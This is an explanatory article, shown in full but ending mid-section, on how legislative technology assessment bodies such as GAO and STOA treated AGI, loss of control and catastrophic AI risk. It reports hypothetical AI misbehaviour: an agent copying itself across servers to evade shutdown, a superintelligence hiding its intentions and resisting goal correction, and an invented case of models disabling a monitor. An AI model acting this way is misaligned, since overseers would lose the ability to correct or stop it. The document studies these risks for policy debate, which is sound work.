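# How legislative technology assessments treated artificial general intelligence and catastrophic AI risk

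## The bodies that assess technology for legislatures, and the AI risks at issue

A technology assessment is a study, written for decision-makers, of what a technology does, what effects it may have and how they could respond. Several legislatures have an office, panel or committee that produces such studies for their members. These bodies mostly study subjects like irrigation, 5G networks or palm oil. Since the late 2010s they have also written a good deal about artificial intelligence (AI), and occasionally about whether it could escape human control or help someone kill a great many people.

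Technology assessment for legislatures began in the US Congress. Through the 1960s members complained that the executive branch had scientists to advise it and they had none. In a 1972 debate Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", and that October Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The Congressional Research Service (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, counts about 750 assessments, background papers and other products over the next two decades. Congress ended the office's funding in 1995, during a wider drive to shrink government. Critics had called the office slow and sometimes biased, and said it duplicated the work of other agencies. Congress never repealed the founding law, though, and members keep trying to bring the office back. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan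 push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reported on the latest bill in November 2026 and gave AI as a reason for it.

In Washington, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over the work. It began doing technology assessments in 2002, and in January 2019 it gathered its specialists into a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), that team grew from 49 people to a projected 175 and published 32 assessments in its first six years. Two of them were on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

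France had its own office, OPECST, by 1983. The Assemblée nationale's *L’Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* (2023) recounts that parliament voted unanimously to create this joint office of both chambers after finding that it could not judge the government's nuclear and space programmes independently. The Dutch Rathenau Instituut dates from 1986 and the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) from 1987. The German Bundestag, which saw OTA as a model in many respects, hired a research centre in Karlsruhe in 1990 to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). The UK Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). All of these belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which lists 14 full members and 10 associates, including the United States through GAO.

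### How a report comes about

The bodies differ a good deal in who picks a subject, who writes the report and who checks it.

| Body | Who picks the subject | Who writes | Who checks or approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO (United States) | Congress, by request or by law, or GAO itself | GAO staff | Outside experts; federal agencies where appropriate |
| STOA (European Parliament) | A panel of members, from proposals by committees and individual members | Mostly outside contractors | Members can request a peer review |
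| OPECST (France) | The bureau of either chamber, or a committee | Members of parliament, as rapporteurs | All 36 members of the office, by vote |
| POST (United Kingdom) | POST's authors and head, with advice from a board | POST staff | POST staff; outside experts by invitation |
| TAB (Germany) | The Bundestag's research committee, from proposals by committees and party groups | TAB staff, with commissioned expert opinions | A group with one member from each party, then the committee |
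| Rathenau Instituut (Netherlands) | The institute itself; parliament and ministries can also ask | Institute staff | The institute's own quality protocol |

GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) describes the steps of an assessment. Staff first discuss the study's scope with the members of Congress who requested it, if any did. GAO starts many assessments itself so that one study can serve several committees. Staff also consider how mature the technology is and whether the study should include possible policies. Next they do preliminary research and find outside experts, sometimes through the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies. They then collect and weigh evidence, draft their findings, and send the draft for comment to outside experts and to any federal agencies whose work it concerns.

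In France, members of parliament write the assessments themselves. OPECST appoints rapporteurs from among its 18 deputies and 18 senators, usually one from each chamber, with one from the majority and the other from the opposition. The rapporteurs hold hearings and can demand documents from state bodies, except those concerning defence or state security. The other members then vote on whether to publish the report. Delvenne's *Analyse socio-institutionnelle de l’Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST)* classes this as the parliamentary-committee model, in which the deputies themselves take part.

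The European Parliament's STOA panel has 27 members, according to *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024). The members choose the projects, but research institutes, universities and consultancies carry out most of them. This arrangement has caused friction. After a quarrel over a pharmaceuticals study, the panel had to decide whether its members should have any role in assuring academic quality, or any say in when a study was ready to publish, according to Science|Business in *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy*.

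Germany and the Netherlands give the researchers more independence from politicians. TAB's *About us* states that TAB's head and staff take no instructions from the Bundestag, although a group of Bundestag members recommends whether to approve and publish each report. The Rathenau Instituut's *About us* states that its staff of about 60 draw up their own work programme. POST is part of Parliament, but its authors and head decide what to include in a briefing, according to POST's *Editorial policy*. POST's *About our board* states that its board of MPs, peers, outside experts and officials meets every quarter and advises on topics.

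These arrangements affect what a legislature hears about a risk that experts dispute. A French rapporteur hears twenty witnesses, makes a personal judgement and defends it before colleagues. A STOA study depends more on the contractor that won the work.

A full OPECST study runs to several hundred pages and takes six to eighteen months, long enough for AI developers to replace the models it describes. OPECST therefore borrowed a shorter format from the British, a four-page note that takes four to eight weeks. GAO has a two-page equivalent that takes about three months. EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states in its Austrian contribution that technology assessment "has to be even faster than before". Short briefings also go out of date, and POST does not normally update its briefings after publication.

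The official definitions do not bar these bodies from assessing AI systems that do not exist yet. GAO's definition covers indirect and delayed effects, and both present and foreseen consequences. STOA's *Projects* reserves "technology assessment" for relatively well-understood advances and uses "scientific foresight" for uncertain trends, including unlikely ones, that might matter in 20 to 50 years. A study of superintelligence could go under either heading, depending on how far off the panel believed superintelligence was.

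### Options and recommendations

Most of these bodies do not tell legislators what to do. In their assessments, GAO's staff list policy options, which are possible actions for legislatures, agencies, standards organisations or companies, and give the advantages and drawbacks of each without endorsing any. GAO's audits do make recommendations. When GAO (2019) laid out its plans for the new team, it promised Congress separate standards for assessments and described policy options as a broader base of information for decisions.

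This restraint is largely political. An office that works for every party would quickly lose credibility if it took sides on a bill. For the same reason, OTA's designers wanted it to inform debate without recommending specific actions, though some members of Congress still accused it of bias.

OPECST is the main exception among the bodies described here. Its rapporteurs submit recommendations along with their conclusions, and the office usually adopts them unanimously. The rapporteurs are elected politicians, so taking a position is their job. Some GAO assessments lack even options. A team leaves them out if it does not define a policy objective, the overall aim that any action would serve. By February 2021, only four GAO assessments had included options.

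### Committees, research services and safety institutes

Three other kinds of institution write about AI for governments and legislatures, and readers easily confuse them with assessment bodies.

A select committee is a group of legislators who question witnesses on a subject, usually to examine the government's work, and publish recommendations in their own name. POST exists mainly to support such committees in the UK. OPECST is similar to a select committee, but its legal task is to inform parliament about the consequences of scientific and technological choices.

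Legislative research services, such as the Congressional Research Service or the House of Commons Library, answer members' questions and write background papers on any subject before the legislature. They seldom run their own projects with commissioned studies and outside review. The line between these services and technology assessment bodies is not sharp. STOA's staff work inside the European Parliament's research service, and the Congressional Research Service's paper on OTA lists options for Congress much as an assessment would.

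Government AI safety institutes, the first of which was the UK's, belong to the executive. Their staff run capability evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, including dangerous tasks. Legislatures' assessment bodies mostly work from documents, interviews and other people's experiments. The law that created OTA forbids it to operate a laboratory or test facility.

### The risks and how they became a public subject

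Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. For example, a single system might be able to do both an accountant's job and an editor's about as well as a competent person, and to learn a third job. Some definitions are based on the economic value of the work and others on the ability to learn, so a forecast about AGI means little without its definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, such as a system that outperforms the best human teams in drug design, law and military planning. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

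Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might copy itself to servers in several countries and keep moving money after its developer has shut down the original, with nobody able to find all the copies. A self-driving car crash is not loss of control in this sense, because the operator can take the car off the road. Misuse for mass harm means deliberately using AI to cause very large harm, as when a terrorist group relies on a model's advice to produce a biological weapon.

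Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of essential systems, such as a cyberattack that cut off power and water across a large country for weeks. Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur without many deaths, for example if AI surveillance made a worldwide dictatorship impossible to overthrow. Loss of control and misuse are ways harm could happen, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how large and lasting it would be. An author can therefore take the threat of AI-assisted bioweapons very seriously without being interested in extinction.

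Until late 2022, few people besides specialists discussed these topics. On 30 November that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chatbot, and within months legislators were asking what such systems might do next. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The UK launched its safety institute at the same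 time, and the summit commissioned the scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report.

### Four levels of treatment

An assessment can mention loss of control without giving a legislator any useful information about it. A four-level scale distinguishes mentioning a risk from analyzing it. The example sentences in the table are invented, and all concern loss of control.

| Level | Test | Invented sentence |
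|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | The authors write nothing about the risk under any name | "Biased training data can lead a hiring system to turn down good candidates." |
| Set aside | The authors name the risk and decline to examine it, with or without a reason | "Fears of machines escaping human control are speculative and fall outside our scope." |
| Described | The authors explain the risk or report who worries about it, but do not both weigh evidence and set out an action | "Some researchers warn that future systems may resist attempts to switch them off." |
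| Assessed with evidence and options | The authors weigh evidence and set out at least one action with its advantages and drawbacks | "Three of eight models disabled a monitor in tests; a duty to report such results would give early warning but burden small firms." |

The first sentence describes discrimination, which is a real problem but a different risk from loss of control. A report with only sentences like this would get the level "not mentioned" for loss of control, however well it covered discrimination. Each report gets a separate level for each risk, based on its fullest passage on that risk.

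An assessment that presents good evidence but no possible action stays at "described". A recommendation counts as an action if the assessment also gives the recommendation's drawbacks. Without this rule, OPECST and the select committees could never reach the top level.

The scale does not measure alarm, so authors who examine the evidence, judge a risk to be small and still weigh the case for monitoring it have assessed that risk. The scale favours longer reports, because four pages leave little room for evidence and options on every risk. A low level for a short briefing may therefore reflect its format more than its authors' views.

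## Expert forums and commissioned essays, 2017 to 2018

In March 2018, two days apart, the US Congress received an assessment of AI from GAO and the European Parliament received one from STOA. Both drew on meetings of invited experts held in 2017. GAO gathered 21 people in Washington, and its staff merged their remarks into a single account. STOA invited a keynote speaker and four panellists to Brussels, then published separate essays by the panellists that contradict one another. GAO's main text has only a few sentences on general AI, while two of the four STOA essays are almost entirely about it.

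### GAO's forum

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, covers an expert forum held on 6 and 7 July 2017. To prepare, GAO's staff interviewed experts, read the literature and chose four sectors to study closely: cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. They wanted a varied set of sectors in which they thought AI could have serious consequences. With help from the National Academies, they picked participants from universities, companies, government and non-profits, and sent them profiles of the four sectors beforehand. Each participant gave at least one talk, usually of about seven minutes, and open discussion followed each session.

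The staff turned the transcript into an outline, sent it to the participants for comment, and later sent them the draft. Two outside experts who had not attended also reviewed the draft, one for its technical content and the other for its economics. In the published text, "forum participants" means that more than one person contributed to a point. GAO gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how many of the 21 participants shared a concern or how many disagreed. GAO also quotes participants without naming them, and warns that individual views may not be those of all participants, their organisations or GAO.

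The staff defined general AI as a system whose intelligence is "comparable to that of a human, or beyond" in every kind of situation people deal with. The words "or beyond" put AGI and superintelligence into one category. The staff gave two examples, H.A.L., the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Lieutenant Commander Data, the loyal android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, but did not discuss the contrast between them. They wrote that "some observers" thought general AI unlikely for decades, then discussed what policy could do in the interim. They did not name the observers or cite a source for the forecast, which they repeated six pages later.

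For the nearer future, GAO borrowed a scheme from John Launchbury's 2016 presentation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the first wave of AI, programmers write down an expert's rules, as in tax software. In the second, systems learn patterns from data. Third-wave systems would adapt to new situations and explain their reasoning to users. The example is a ship that navigates by itself for months, avoiding other vessels. In this scheme, AI becomes easier to understand as it becomes more capable, which leaves little reason to ask whether people might lose control of it.

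Several participants raised problems of safety and malicious use. One described images that could make a computer mistake a stop sign for a yield sign with complete confidence. Another warned that an enemy who corrupted the data could sabotage vehicles, security systems and weapons that depend on AI. The cybersecurity profile added that attackers can automate too, and that a defender has to block every intrusion while an attacker needs only one to succeed. One participant suggested security ratings like the crash-test star ratings for cars, and a framework for dividing security costs and liability for breaches between manufacturers and users.

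A few remarks came closer to loss of control. One participant asked whether AI might become competent enough to manipulate vulnerable people, such as those with dementia. Another said that designers would have to build systems for settings where nobody can foresee everything that could go wrong. A third imagined a trading program that learns to make money by manipulating the market. It was unclear how anyone could prosecute the program's creator, because the law on manipulation depends on intent. The example resembles worries about superintelligence on a small scale, since the program reaches its goal in a way its maker may never have intended. But the bank can still switch the program off, and nobody at the forum is on record as asking about a system that could prevent its own shutdown.

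GAO's main text rates "not mentioned" for loss of control on the four-level scale. Its passages on malicious use cover hacking and sabotage but not mass harm. This is weak evidence that the experts thought such risks unimportant, because GAO had invited people who knew about policing algorithms, stock-market surveillance and self-driving cars, and asked them about those subjects. One participant, Jack Clark, came from OpenAI, a company whose declared aim was to build general AI safely, and spoke on "AI in the greater interest of humanity". The quotations are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which of the recorded views were Clark's.

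### The June 2018 hearing

Three months after GAO published its assessment, two subcommittees of the same House committee held a hearing on AI. The hearing's purpose, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), was to understand the state of the technology and "the difference between narrow and general intelligence". Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing poker. According to its charter, the hearing would also cover research towards AGI and its "game-changing potential". The witnesses on 26 June were Timothy Persons, GAO's chief scientist, who had led the assessment; Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI; and Fei-Fei Li of AI4ALL, an education non-profit. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, had a medical emergency and sent a written statement.

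Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, defined AGI as "intelligent behavior across a range of cognitive tasks" and said that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". She quoted Elon Musk calling AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, and asked whether AGI might one day mean that "we will lose control over machines of our own creation". She called the idea far-fetched but acknowledged that scientists were discussing it, then turned to cybersecurity, privacy, the economy and jobs, which she said worried her constituents. On the four-level scale, her remarks count as naming loss of control and setting it aside.

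In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, Persons (2018) repeated GAO's definition of general AI and its sentence about "some observers". The rest of the statement followed the forum's agenda, from data sharing to vehicle safety. The committee had called the hearing partly to learn about AGI, but GAO, which assesses technology for Congress, gave it only one paragraph on the subject. The forum had taken place a year earlier to answer other questions, and GAO had little else to offer on AGI.

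GAO had reported that some observers thought general AI was unlikely for decades. Comstock's opening statement dropped both the attribution and the hedge, and presented general AI as decades away. The record does not show whether her staff took the claim from GAO. Legislators could not check a forecast without a named source, and it served as the reason for moving on to other subjects.

Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, was less sure that the subject could wait. He said that AI was the stuff of dreams, and that he strongly feared it could also be the stuff of nightmares. He expected Congress to face questions about living with intelligent robots "a little further down the line". But nearly all his practical questions were about jobs, skills, biased data and competition with other countries.

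### Four essays for the European Parliament

STOA held its workshop in Brussels on 19 October 2017 at the request of María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the European Parliament (MEP) who sat on the STOA panel. In its announcement, STOA (2017) asked whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, opened with a lecture which, according to STOA's summary (2018), argued that human life is getting better and that there is good reason to expect this to continue. Four panellists replied and later wrote up their positions. The European Parliament published these as *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), catalogued as "opinion pieces" with "diverging perspectives". In the introduction to the Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), Philip Boucher of STOA's staff explains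 that the contributors were free to choose their own arguments and style.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued that AI cannot run out of control. He described real AI as many specialised programs, like the gears and springs of a machine. A broken gear, he wrote, can ruin the machine but cannot turn into a killer robot. He then answered three "myths" with three "laws", offered as a layman's summary of decades of research.

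The first myth Bentley disputes is that an AI able to modify itself will become superintelligent. His law is that intelligence develops only under the pressure of difficult and varied problems. A police camera that reads number plates would never get cleverer, even if it could rewrite its own code, because the task does not require it. In nature, most organisms have managed without a brain. He concludes that AI will become only as intelligent as people push it to be. This is a good argument that AI will not become superintelligent by accident, but a poor argument that companies cannot make it so by deliberately setting their systems harder and harder problems, which is how Bentley himself says progress happens.

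The second myth is that an AI with enough simulated neurons or computing power will surpass people. Bentley replied that intelligence needs the right structure, and that each kind of problem needs a different one. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s and which holds that no algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that engineers must invent a new algorithm for every new problem, and that no single method could process speech, drive a car, wash dishes and plan a company's investments.

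Häggström answered in his own essay that the human brain does all of these. Bentley had already written that the brain uses many specialised structures in combination and that engineers do not know how to build anything similar. That makes general AI difficult but not impossible. The theorem also proves less than Bentley needed, because it averages over every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern, while the problems that people and machines face in the world are full of patterns. The general-purpose models of the 2020s have since weakened the claim that every task needs its own algorithm.

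Bentley's third law is about testing. He argued that exponential growth in the number of cases to test holds back AI, which many people expected to improve exponentially because computers did. If an AI tells objects apart only by colour and knows ten colours, it can distinguish ten kinds of thing. If it also recognises ten shades, it can distinguish 100. With 100 such features there are 10<sup>100</sup> kinds, and an engineer who wants to be certain has to check them all. Any change to the design may destroy abilities the system already had, so the checking has to start again. Google had driven its self-driving cars almost 2.8 million kilometres by June 2016 and was still testing them.

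Bentley's third law limits how fast people can build AI that they can trust. It does not stop anyone from releasing partly tested AI, whose behavior in the untested cases would be unknown. Bentley relied on common sense to prevent this, quoting Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who could not see why anyone would install such systems on a large scale without a lot of testing. Miles Brundage's essay in the same collection gives one reason, which is that developers in a race may neglect safety to stay ahead. Without the assumption that developers will test thoroughly, the third law is at least as much a reason for worry as for reassurance.

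Bentley ended with the record of failed predictions. In 1961 the computing pioneer Claude Shannon expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Bentley treated a 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues as the same kind of prediction. Its respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 45 years. He wrote that exaggerated claims bring investment and regulation, then disappointment, and then years in which nobody will fund the field. He wanted legislators to work on road tests for driverless cars, new training for the people who sit in them, and signals to tell pedestrians that a car has detected them.

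The workshop summary in STOA (2017) reports Bentley's view that AI "does not, and will never, have the general intelligence" needed to pose a significant threat to humanity. But if even the best experts cannot forecast AI, neither can Bentley, and he made this forecast without hesitation. His practical advice is sound whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

### Häggström's case and Pinker's objections

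Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, distrusted the workshop's theme. Häggström (2024) explained that he had regarded both optimism and pessimism as departures from what the evidence justifies, so someone who gave humanity a 99% chance of doing well would not necessarily be an optimist. He did accept one kind of optimism as rational, which is to hold "an epistemically well-calibrated view of the future and its uncertainties" and to act on the assumption that what people do now can improve the odds.

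His essay covers unemployment and autonomous weapons before superintelligence, which he called more exotic and speculative but perhaps no less real. He asked whether and when AI development will produce superintelligence, and what a superintelligent AI would be inclined to do. He saw a risk only if superintelligence will be developed and might be inclined to do something dangerous. At the workshop, Bentley had disputed the first condition and Pinker the second.

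Häggström assumed that the mind is a product of physical matter and reasoned that evolution is unlikely to have made the human brain the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter. Better arrangements probably exist, and a computer could in principle simulate one, though nobody knows how hard such a program would be to find. He cited a survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most cited AI researchers. The median date given for human-level AI was 2050, with a median 50% chance of superintelligence within the following 30 years, but individual answers ranged across the century and beyond. Häggström concluded that superintelligence might come in decades, in centuries or never, and that Bentley's certainty required "dogmatic faith" (in translation). He also warned against assuming that an uncertain date must be distant.

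For the second question he used what he called the Omohundro–Bostrom theory, after Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. It has two parts:

- The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to steer the world towards a goal, and a very able system could pursue a goal that people find idiotic. His example, from Bostrom, is a factory AI that improves itself and then turns the planet into paperclips.
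- The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. An AI that wants paperclips will make more of them if it stays switched on, acquires resources and improves its own design. It may also hide its intentions until people can no longer stop it.

The AI would also protect its final goal. If it considered giving up paperclips to conserve ecosystems, it would judge the change by its current goal and reject it, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Häggström inferred that people must give an AI acceptable goals before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it would resist any correction. This is the problem of alignment, which is partly technical (how to put the chosen goals into the machine) and partly ethical (who chooses them).

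Häggström quotes Pinker as replying at the workshop that a machine whose goal was survival might indeed destroy us, and that the solution was to avoid building such stupid systems. Häggström objected that under his theory nobody has to give the machine that goal, since it would adopt survival as a means to any other goal it had. Pinker made his case more fully in an essay that ArtsJournal excerpts in *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* He wrote that a system that pursued one goal and ignored every other "is not artificially intelligent: it's artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would build it and give it power. He added that people wrongly assume that intelligence brings a will to power, because the two happen to occur together in humans.

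Pinker's remark about the will to power is a fair criticism of many films, but it does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which requires only that a machine have a goal and some ability to plan. His other claim, that sensible societies would not empower such a machine, is about institutions, and evidence could bear on it. Häggström offered some in reply to Pinker's statement at the workshop that only a madman would build swarms of killer robots and that madmen cannot do modern engineering alone. He pointed out that large, well-organised teams had built the atomic bomb.

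The weak point in Häggström's own argument is the theory. He admitted that nobody has proved it as mathematicians prove a theorem. It describes an AI with one fixed goal and long-range plans, and in 2018 no one could show that the first very capable systems would be like that.

### Brundage's conditions and Metzinger's charter

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at the University of Oxford, argued that AI could bring enormous benefits if humanity deals with the dangers, but he did not say what was likely to happen. He spent most of his essay on the benefits. AI makes skills as easy to copy as software, so a single translation program can serve millions of people at once. From this he derived three reasons for hope. AI could speed up work, including science. It could help people cooperate, for example by monitoring arms-control agreements so closely that neither side could cheat.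 It could also support a society in which nobody has to work for a living.

The essay first sets out demanding conditions, however. People must learn to make AI systems pursue the intended goals without causing harm or resisting human control. They must also prevent a few actors from seizing the wealth and power that AI creates, avoid development races that reward carelessness, and stop malicious use. On malicious use, Brundage cited a report that he and others had published a month earlier. *4 Things Everyone Should Fear About Artificial Intelligence and the Future* (Vanian, 2018) noted that Brundage and his coauthors on that report were not concerned with robots taking over the world. Brundage thought that the more extreme safety problems, such as an AI that evades shutdown, were unlikely with the systems of 2018, but he called solving them essential in the long run.

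In his conclusion, Brundage wrote that he knew of no reason the difficulties could not be overcome, but also that nobody could be sure humans would survive to enjoy the results. He did not estimate how likely the good outcome is, because his description of it assumes that the conditions hold.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, made fifteen recommendations to the Parliament. They also appeared that year in Stiftung Mercator's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a German collection of policy papers. The central one is a charter for AI. Metzinger reasoned that strict safety rules in one country would push research into countries with lax ones, much as taxes push companies into tax havens, and that only rules binding every country investing in the research could prevent this. He therefore recommended that the EU write its own charter at once and begin negotiating a global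 one in parallel. He considered success very unlikely under existing incentives.

He also wanted the EU to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons on its territory. As these weapons react faster, each side has reason to hand more decisions to machines, until it becomes rational to give up almost all human control. Politicians might then be unable to stop the arms race. Humans could lose control in this way without superintelligence or machines with strange goals, and Bentley's three laws give no reason to think otherwise.

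Other recommendations were further from legislators' usual concerns. Metzinger asked for a ban on research that might produce conscious machines, because such machines could suffer and copying them would multiply the suffering. He also asked when it would be right to abandon a line of AI research, giving as one example research that could lead to self-improving systems not reliably aligned with human values. He cited as a precedent the influenza researchers who had voluntarily paused experiments that made dangerous strains more transmissible. Because technology moves faster than law, he wanted money for new institutions, such as a committee that would coordinate the many bodies working on AI and give early warning of trouble.

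The collection is rated "described" on the four-level scale for loss of control. Häggström weighs evidence and recommends work on alignment, but does not discuss what that work might cost or displace. Metzinger proposes several actions and is frank about the obstacles, but does not estimate what Europe would lose by a ban. The collection is also rated "described" for misuse for mass harm, mainly because of its passages on autonomous weapons.

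Giménez Barbat's foreword sides with Bentley. She warned legislators against the temptation to regulate problems that do not exist, and blamed an ancestral pessimism for exaggerated fears such as a superintelligence that turns on humanity. She presented Bentley's view as the correction, writing that the idea of robots wanting to dominate the world was pure science fiction. She cited Häggström only for an estimate of AI's economic value, which the Spanish edition gives as $30 billion instead of the $50 trillion in his essay. She did not mention that the three panellists other than Bentley all treated control of very capable AI as a serious problem.

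The three-to-one split among the STOA essays is not a measure of expert opinion either. STOA chose four people from four disciplines for a lively debate, and another four might have split differently. The essays are useful because each gives a full argument under its author's name, so a reader can find where two authors' reasoning diverges. GAO's report hides those points because staff combined 21 people's views into a single account. However, GAO's participants and reviewers had a chance to correct the text, whereas STOA's authors did not have to answer one another. Neither the GAO forum nor the STOA essays can produce a probability estimate.

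### Small probabilities and large stakes

Häggström's essay gives no figure for the chance of catastrophe. He concluded only that one was plausible enough to make prevention worth studying. Metzinger ended with the more explicit principle that costly precautions can be worthwhile even against an unlikely risk if enough is at stake. The principle came from a paper he had co-written for the Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin, and it rests on expected value, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

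Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of superintelligence this century, a 10% chance that its goals would then conflict with ours, and a 5% chance that people would then fail to stop it. The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million. That is 160 times as many as from a fault in driverless cars that was certain to kill 50,000 people.

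Expected deaths alone do not justify a precaution, because the precaution may not work. Suppose a research programme costs €1 billion and the legislature normally spends up to €1 million to save a life. The programme must then save at least 1,000 lives in expectation. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, and *r* is the share of that risk the programme removes, the programme saves an expected *p* × *r* × 8 billion lives. It is worth its cost when *p* × *r* is at least 1 in 8 million.

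| Share of the risk removed (*r*) | Lowest probability of catastrophe (*p*) that justifies the programme |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 80 |

At the invented probability of 1 in 1,000, the programme passes easily in the first two rows and fails in the third. The result depends as much on how well the precaution works as on how likely the disaster is. The calculation can also include Bentley's complaint that alarm distracts from present dangers. If the programme drew attention away from car safety and led to 1,000 more road deaths, it would have to save 2,000 lives to pass, and every probability in the right-hand column would double.

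The obvious objection is that nobody can know *p*, because superintelligence has never existed and there are no past cases to count. Surveys of researchers collect opinions, and Shannon's forecast shows how unreliable eminent opinion can be. Replacing the 20% with one in a million reverses the answer in the second row. A worse difficulty is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of vast harm always take priority, a parliament must attend to whoever describes the worst catastrophe and will never address ordinary risks such as road safety.

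Häggström's reply to Bentley answers part of this. Not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. To reject the programme in the first row, a legislator must be confident that the chance is below 1 in 800,000, and a poor record of forecasting makes such confidence harder to defend. If the legislator cannot decide between 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion and gives each equal weight, the average is about 1 in 200, because the smaller figure adds almost nothing. If the larger figure gets a weight of only one in a thousand, the average is about 1 in 100,000, which is still above the first row's threshold.

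Pascal's mugging is harder to dismiss, but Häggström set out an argument in steps, and Bentley and Pinker each attacked a particular one. A threat without such an argument gives a legislator no reason to assign it a probability of even 1 in 800,000. This reply cannot provide a value for *r*, however, because none of the four authors gave evidence of how much alignment research or a charter would reduce the danger. The argument is therefore a good reason not to ignore the risk, and it supports fairly cheap measures such as research and monitoring. It is a weak basis for a sweeping ban, where the costs are large and the benefit is a guess.

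The expected date also affects the result. GAO's "decades" and the 45 years in the survey that Bentley mocked are roughly the same forecast, but people drew opposite conclusions from it. Comstock took it as permission to turn to other things, while Häggström thought that alignment might take decades, which would leave no time to spare. If, hypothetically, superintelligence were 40 years away and alignment took 30, a parliament that waited until superintelligence was 20 years away would start ten years too late. The drawback of starting early is that researchers in 2018 could not know what kind of system they would have to control, so some of their work would have been on the wrong kind.

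## Staff studies that separated present AI from speculative AI, 2019 to 2020

Philip Boucher, the STOA staff member who had introduced the four conflicting essays of 2018, wrote two briefings on AI in March 2019 and a full study in June 2020. He assessed existing AI and speculative AI separately, and did not try to settle whether Häggström or Bentley was right.

*How artificial intelligence works* (Boucher, 2019) separated present AI from speculative AI because people had confused the two. It described AI as an umbrella term that covers both tools that help doctors to identify cancer and self-replicating robots that could enslave humanity centuries from now. One person can call AI harmless and another can call it terribly dangerous without disagreeing, because they have different machines in mind.

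### Sorting by readiness

The companion briefing, *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), applied this division to risks. Its eight pages cover the opportunities and challenges of AI "with reference to the functionality and readiness of the technology". Half of the briefing is about the effects of existing systems, and half is about effects that depend on developments that may never happen. Most of the speculative effects are extreme versions of present ones, as the pairs below show. The pairs come from this briefing and the 2020 study, which has the same division.

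| Subject | Present | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People trust automated advice over their own judgement and lose their skills | AI directs its own development and escapes control |
| Work | Platform workers have little access to the algorithms that direct them | Machines replace nearly all workers |
| Concentration of power | Large firms use their data to attract users, who supply more data | One company or state runs the AI behind transport or security |
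| War | The Harpy drone finds and destroys radar systems without supervision | Armies of humanoid robots |
| Machine minds | Virtual assistants imitate emotions they do not have | Conscious AI that can suffer |

Fully autonomous weapons do not fit this division well. The 2019 briefing covers them in both halves, although Boucher wrote that they were "certainly within the capabilities of today's AI". In the speculative half he discussed whether countries could agree on a ban and enforce it, so he was treating the politics as speculative, not the technology.

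### The argument of the 2019 briefing

Boucher described two kinds of runaway AI. In one, a system develops its own goals and hides its abilities until it is too powerful to control. In the other, the paperclip scenario that Häggström had used, the system keeps the goal people gave it. Boucher argued that gradual improvement could produce neither. Existing systems did useful things with images and language, but they could not understand or create as humans do and had trouble putting problems in context. Overcoming these limits would take a paradigm shift, a change of basic method like the earlier move from hand-written rules to learning from data.

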